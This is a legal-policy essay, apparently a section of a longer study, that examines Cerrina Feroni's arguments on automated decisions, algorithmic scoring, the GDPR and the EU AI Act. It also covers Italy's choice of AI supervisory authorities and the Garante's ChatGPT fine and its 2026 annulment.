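The EU Court of Justice has since closed one gap in Article 22 with its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency Schufa. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank took the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it had not calculated it. The court also confirmed the guidelines'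 view that Article 22 is a prohibition.

*SCHUFA* supports her reading and takes it further. She defines an automated decision by whether a human could have changed the result, which puts the focus on the bank clerk. After *SCHUFA*, a company that rates reputations is subject to Article 22 if its clients rely heavily on the rating, even though they make the final choice. The company could still use the exception for explicit consent.

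*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a mobile phone operator that had refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the company might, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If it relied on trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

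Both this judgment and the Italian order of 2023 hold that people do not need the mathematics, but they concern different stages. The Italian judges, applying pre-GDPR law, considered what a person must know before agreeing to a rating, while the EU court considered what a person may learn about a result that already affects them. Information about the result is more useful to someone who wants to contest it. Brutti (2024), in *Mito del consenso e rating reputazionale*, doubts that a right to explanation is always an effective remedy and suggests rereading the Mevaluate case in light of *SCHUFA*. His doubt seems right for the dignity problem, since an explanation helps a person correct a rating but does not help them avoid being rated.

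The AI Act's ban on social scoring is closer to what Cerrina Feroni wants, because it has no exception for consent. A business that used someone's school record and tax history to refuse them an unrelated contract might well violate the ban. She doesn't mention the ban in her English essay, although it would have strengthened her case.

It might not have covered Mevaluate, however, because the Act applies only to AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. Galli thinks it is an exaggeration to call Mevaluate's system AI, because it applied a fixed series of instructions and did not learn from data. The GDPR applies no matter how a company calculates its score, which is a good reason to keep it at the centre of the argument.

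### Machines that doubt themselves

Cerrina Feroni ends the scoring essay with an epistemological argument against a view she attributes to data scientists, that a machine with a perfect database would make perfect choices. She draws on a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the empire it depicts. Such a map would be as complex as reality and so useless for making decisions. Data are useful because they leave things out, so a machine that relies on them can always make mistakes.

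Algorithms work with numbers, whereas ethics is concerned with moral value, which Cerrina Feroni thinks only humans can perceive. She wants algoretics to provide a common language that translates moral value into something a machine can compute. Its basic rule is that the machine must "doubt itself", meaning that it must ask a human to act whenever it is not certain that it is protecting human value. She says developers can achieve this by building statistical methods into the system.

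Cerrina Feroni shows that machines are fallible, but people are too, and they also decide on incomplete information, so fallibility alone doesn't justify handing a case to a human. Her better reason is her claim about moral value, together with the fact that a person can answer for a decision.

Her rule is partly feasible. Many models attach a probability to each prediction, and developers can check whether those probabilities are reliable. If they are, and a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers an 80% chance of repaying, about 800 should repay. Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a simple correction removed much of the error. But the correction works best when new cases resemble those used to make it.

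It also doesn't help with facts that the data leave out or distort, the problem she illustrates with her map. A model trained on skewed records, like the Dutch one, may give an innocent foreign family a 90% risk of fraud. A rule that refers only uncertain cases to an official would miss that family, because a 90% score wouldn't count as uncertain.

Moral doubt is even harder to measure. A lender can test a model by checking later whether borrowers repaid, but no comparable record shows whether refusing a loan respected the borrower's dignity. Developers would have to choose a measurable proxy, and Cerrina Feroni does not say what it should be or who should choose it. Her rule would also do little in her main example, because Mevaluate's algorithm always produced a single result from the same inputs and had no probability from which to derive doubt.

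Human review has problems of its own. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He warned that the promise of a human check can make a faulty system look acceptable. At Mevaluate, human consultants checked that documents were genuine, but the algorithm calculated the rating. The consultants also advised the people whose documents they vouched for, as the Tribunale di Roma noted, which is an awkward combination.

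Human review also takes time. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and refers 5% of them to officials who spend 20 minutes on each, the reviews take about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time post. If it refers half, they take about ten times as long. An agency that wants to save money therefore has a reason to set the system to refer fewer cases or to shorten the reviews. Review is more likely to work if officials see the evidence behind a score, have time to examine it and can overrule the system without having to give more justification than they would for agreeing with it.

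### Whether technology is neutral

In her 2022 preface, Cerrina Feroni writes that technology is neutral and that only its use makes it good or bad. Yet she opens the same text by saying that the machine's autonomy in making decisions distinguishes AI. In the later essay on scoring, AI systems are "a new species among machines", trained rather than programmed, which share the world with humans but reason differently.

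The two views can both be true, since a trained system might have no moral purpose of its own and still behave in ways its makers did not foresee. But then good use is not enough, because a careful user can still get a harmful result from a system that someone else trained badly. Cerrina Feroni's own praise for data protection by design supports this conclusion. In the Key4biz essay, she says it puts values into the technical design itself, so a product may already favour some interests over others before anyone uses it.

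Her argument from dignity is even harder to reconcile with neutrality. In the scoring essay, she warns that the very idea of letting an algorithm "review" a person is dangerous, however worthy the company's declared aim. She is objecting to a kind of tool as well as to its misuse. Her objection also has little to do with a new kind of machine, since Mevaluate's algorithm was an ordinary, programmed one.

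## How the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, and who should supervise AI

Cerrina Feroni wants data protection law to stay at the centre of AI regulation, so she had to explain how it would work alongside a law written specifically for AI. The GDPR governs what controllers do with personal data, while the AI Act governs the technology they use. In her 2023 Key4biz essay, she calls the two laws formally complementary but warns that together they could lead to over-regulation. She was writing about a draft of the AI Act, and the final version addresses some of her objections better than others.

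### Her objections and the final Act

Cerrina Feroni objected that the draft AI Act's definition of AI was wide enough to include statistical methods, and the EU later narrowed it. Under Article 3 of the final Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce results such as predictions or decisions, so a credit model that learns from past loans can still count as AI.

She also argued that most of the draft's high-risk areas, such as education, welfare benefits and immigration, involve personal data, and that the Act would apply on its own only in infrastructure. The final list largely supports her, since seven of its eight areas mainly concern people. But she leaves out the safety components of products, which can also be high-risk. Some of these, such as software that controls a lift's safety functions, may process no personal data.

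Cerrina Feroni expected that data protection law would probably prevail where both laws apply. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, with narrow exceptions for using sensitive data to correct bias and for reusing data in supervised trials. An employer who buys a CV-sorting system that meets every requirement of the AI Act therefore still needs a legal basis for processing applicants' data.

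Her example of duplication was the impact assessment, and the final Act added another one. Under Article 27, some organisations must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Many of them must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Article 27 reduces the paperwork by letting them rely on that assessment where it already meets the same requirements. They may still face two regulators, because they report the rights assessment to the authority that supervises AI but consult the data protection authority if a high risk to people's data remains.

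Cerrina Feroni noted that the draft AI Act aimed to protect individuals but gave them nothing like the right to human intervention in Article 22 GDPR. The final Act adds a right to complain and, in Article 86, a right to an explanation. If an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to take a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if a human took the decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 may miss. But it doesn't entitle the person to have the decision changed, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Her point that people need the GDPR to challenge a decision is still largely correct.

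Her broader contrast has also held up. The GDPR makes the controller responsible for working out how to protect people, and gives those people rights against the controller. The AI Act mainly addresses developers, who can show compliance by following technical standards agreed in advance. A developer can follow a standard without knowing who will be affected, but a controller must justify a particular use of particular people's data. This difference is a reason to keep both laws and weakens her complaint that they repeat each other.

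### Article 25 as a constitutional rule

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, best expresses Cerrina Feroni's view of technology. She calls it almost constitutional in two senses. In the strict sense, it sets a founding requirement for how algorithmic processes are built and work. In the broad sense, it brings constitutional rights into the digital world, because designers have to consider a person's rights before the system exists.

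This phrase describes the aim of Article 25 well, but the article's legal rank is lower than the phrase suggests. Article 25 is ordinary EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council can amend. They cannot amend the right to data protection in Article 8 of the Charter, from which Article 25 draws its importance.

Article 25 of the GDPR does not bind developers. The AI Act partly makes up for this, because its duties on high-risk systems apply to developers even if they never process anyone's data once the system is in use. The overlap that worries Cerrina Feroni is useful here. Without the AI Act, a public body could be responsible for a badly designed system that it had no power to redesign.

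### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two "digital omnibus" regulations, one to amend the AI Act and the other to amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The first would delay the high-risk duties until standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for products. The Commission also wanted to let developers use sensitive data, under safeguards, to correct bias in AI systems generally.

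The GDPR proposal matters more for her argument. The Commission wanted to confirm that developing and running AI can be a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, although the controller must still weigh that interest against people's rights. It also wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, which would make it look less like the general ban she takes it to be. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm (June 2026), still discussed what might emerge from the omnibus.

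To address over-regulation, Cerrina Feroni wanted EU lawmakers to bring the AI Act's idea of risk into line with the GDPR, as the European data protection authorities had recommended in 2021. The Commission's omnibus proposals would instead change the GDPR to better accommodate AI.

### Her case for the Garante

The draft Act let each state choose its own supervisory authority, so Cerrina Feroni could argue for the Garante. In the preface, she calls it the "natural" addressee of the draft's rules on supervision and cites a list of cases as evidence.

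Cerrina Feroni uses past cases to show that the Garante can make a system safer without blocking it. In 2013 it approved the Redditometro, whose algorithm helped the tax agency choose whom to audit, but set conditions to protect taxpayers. In 2016 it approved a bank's plan to detect identity theft by analysing how customers behaved on its website, provided the bank collected only the data it needed.

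The Garante was stricter about health profiling. The health ministry wanted to change how it divided the national health fund among the regions by using an algorithm to group the whole population by chronic illness and income. In March 2020 the Garante objected that no law authorised such profiles, and the Council of State agreed. In May the Garante told the province of Trento that a similar plan for preventive medicine needed an impact assessment first.

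She cites the €20 million fine on Clearview AI as an example of firmness towards a private company. Clearview denied tracking people in Italy, but the Garante investigated after receiving complaints and found that it did. She presents the fine as one of several interventions that prevented much worse consequences. She doesn't report whether Clearview paid or stopped, which matters because the company is based outside the EU.

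In the Key4biz essay, Cerrina Feroni considers two alternatives. The first was to split supervision among existing authorities by sector. She accepts that this is reasonable, since AI is used in every sector, but fears that the authorities would set different rules and supervise with different degrees of strictness, even if they exchanged information. The second was a new authority for digital rights, an idea raised in the Italian parliament. She replies that fundamental rights are not a new subject, even in digital form. That is a rather weak answer, because inspecting the technology takes new skills, even if the rights may be old.

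The first objection to her position concerns those skills. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, so its supervisors must examine technical documentation, test systems and respond to accidents. In the cases she lists, the Garante assessed legal bases, notices to the public, proportionality and security. Those cases give much less evidence of whether it could tell if a model was accurate or robust.

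Some of the cases she cites may not concern AI in the Act's sense. She criticises the draft for treating statistical methods as AI, but counts the Redditometro and Mevaluate's fixed algorithm as part of the Garante's AI experience. Without that broad definition, the Garante's record on AI would look shorter.

Cerrina Feroni claimed that no other authority could match the Garante's knowledge, but she didn't compare it with other authorities. Her claim needed that comparison because it also served her own institution.

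A better argument, which she leaves mostly implicit, is the Garante's independence from the government. Many of her cases involve public bodies, including the tax agency, the health ministry and a province. An agency that answers to the government would find it harder to tell a ministry that its project has no legal basis. The Garante made this argument when it asked the government in July 2024 to name it as the AI authority, according to Business24's *AI, Garante Privacy al governo* (2024).

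### The authorities Italy chose

The government had already named other authorities in its AI bill. In August 2024, Garante Privacy's board gave the bill a favourable opinion with conditions in *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024). The board took note of the government's choice but restated the objections it had sent to parliament and the government in March. Cerrina Feroni took part in the meeting, but Pasquale Stanzione was the rapporteur.

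After losing the main argument, the board asked for a seat on the committee that would coordinate the authorities, and for the power to authorise police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. It also wanted the AI authorities to send it their files whenever a case raised a data protection issue.

The board also argued that the AI Act obliged Italy to make the Garante the supervisor of high-risk systems used in policing, border control and the courts. Article 74(8) requires that supervisor to be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, so the Garante had a strong claim, though not an exclusive one.

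Parliament passed Law 132 in September 2025. It names the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) to accredit and monitor the bodies that check AI systems, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) to supervise the market and impose penalties. The Bank of Italy, the markets regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS keep their roles in finance, and the Garante keeps its existing powers. AgID and ACN are government authorities (Technology's Legal Edge, *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the GDPR's requirement of "complete independence" is stricter.

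Parliament did not follow the Garante on a smaller point either. The Garante had wanted the law to refer to the age of digital consent in the data protection code, so that the age would always be the same in both. *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132* (2025) instead sets the age at 14 directly.

The government approved a draft decree to implement the law on 10 June 2026. On 3 July the minister for relations with parliament asked the committees to examine it urgently, although the Garante's opinion had not yet arrived (Ministro per i rapporti con il Parlamento, 2026). The board gave that opinion, again favourable with conditions, on 14 July in *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (Garante Privacy, 2026).

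The draft gives the Garante only the Article 74(8) role. The board objected that the Garante could not issue guidelines even within that role, and that the draft left it out of the supervised trials of new AI systems. The AI Act requires data protection authorities to take part in those trials if they involve personal data. The board added that the Garante's funding was already too small for its duties. That shortage weakens the case for having given the Garante the whole task of supervising AI, unless parliament had also been willing to pay for it.

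One part of the draft closely follows Cerrina Feroni's thinking. An employer could not leave decisions such as hiring or dismissal to an algorithm alone, and the person making them would need real and autonomous power to decide. The Garante suggested extending this rule to evaluations that could significantly affect someone's job.

Italy thus chose something close to the split that she had warned against. In *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, Marco Cappai (2025) asks how to preserve the Garante's role as custodian of data protection without undermining the aims of the AI rules. Success depends largely on whether the authorities consult each other, and a dispute over the toll payment company Telepass illustrates the consequences when they don't.

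The competition authority fined Telepass €2 million for not telling users of its app that it shared their data with insurers. The Council of State annulled the fine because the authority had not consulted the Garante. According to Sarzana's *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* (2026), the joint chambers of the Cassazione upheld the annulment in June 2026. No Italian statute expressly required the consultation, but the court derived the duty from the EU principle of sincere cooperation. The authority can go ahead alone only if the Garante raises no objection or does not reply within a reasonable time.

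The case partly confirms her fear, since the competition authority's decision was overturned because of poor coordination. It also offers a remedy, because the same principle should oblige ACN to consult the Garante when a case about an AI system depends on whether its use of personal data is lawful.

### ChatGPT and the limits of a national authority

The Garante's proceedings over ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, tested whether data protection law could govern AI without an AI Act. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. Names, email addresses and some payment card details may also have been visible. On 30 March the Garante's president used an urgent procedure to restrict OpenAI's processing of the data of people in Italy.

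On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine demands, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data to train its models and let people object, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to check users' ages and pay for an information campaign in the Italian media.

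By the end of April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven demands. It had published a notice about training, chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, and added an age check at login and forms for objecting. The Garante obtained these changes within weeks using only the GDPR, which is good evidence for Cerrina Feroni's view that the regulation already governs AI.

Correcting errors was harder. The Garante had asked OpenAI for a way to correct false statements about people, or to delete their data if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and offered an email address and a form. A right to accurate data is hard to enforce if the company cannot reliably change what its model produces about a person.

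The board fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the Garante, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training, had informed people poorly and had not checked ages. It had also failed to run the earlier campaign as ordered. The Garante treated the missing age checks as a breach of Article 25, among others, so the fine rested partly on an article that Cerrina Feroni considers almost constitutional. In a commentary, the Cross-Border Data Forum questioned whether the fine was proportionate, because it was close to Clearview's, but considered the findings difficult to contest.

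Cerrina Feroni was the rapporteur for this decision, so it is the AI case most closely linked with her name. The decision was the board's, however. Her preface and her Key4biz essay both predate the restriction, so neither gives her view of the case.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), in judgment 4153/2026, annulled the decision in full. The judge held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", and she did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the one-stop shop, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of that country when its processing affects people in several states. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

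The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The GDPR does not expressly cover such a change. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The opinion describes the problem as "mainly" one of continuing infringements, and she read this as not excluding infringements that had ended. She also objected that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the merits before knowing which authority was competent.

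Her rule is clear and easy to apply, but it may leave some conduct unpunished. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues instead in its published summary that the judge never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. A company under investigation in several countries could then escape all pending fines by opening an office in one of them. This seems the stronger criticism, since moving a case to Ireland protects people only if the Irish authority has the power to decide it.

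The Garante says in a notice that it has temporarily removed the decision from its website. Italian law allows such a judgment to be challenged only before the Cassazione, on points of law. ADVANT Nctm's June 2026 analysis mentions no such challenge, but describes the Italian chapter as closed only "for now".

After the ruling, the Garante could still restrict a dangerous service for a short time, because the GDPR lets a national authority adopt urgent provisional measures even where another authority takes the lead. But it usually could not take the final decision on a company established elsewhere in the EU. Choosing the Garante as Italy's main AI authority would not have solved this, because the AI Act puts the European Commission, through its AI Office, in charge of supervising general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT.
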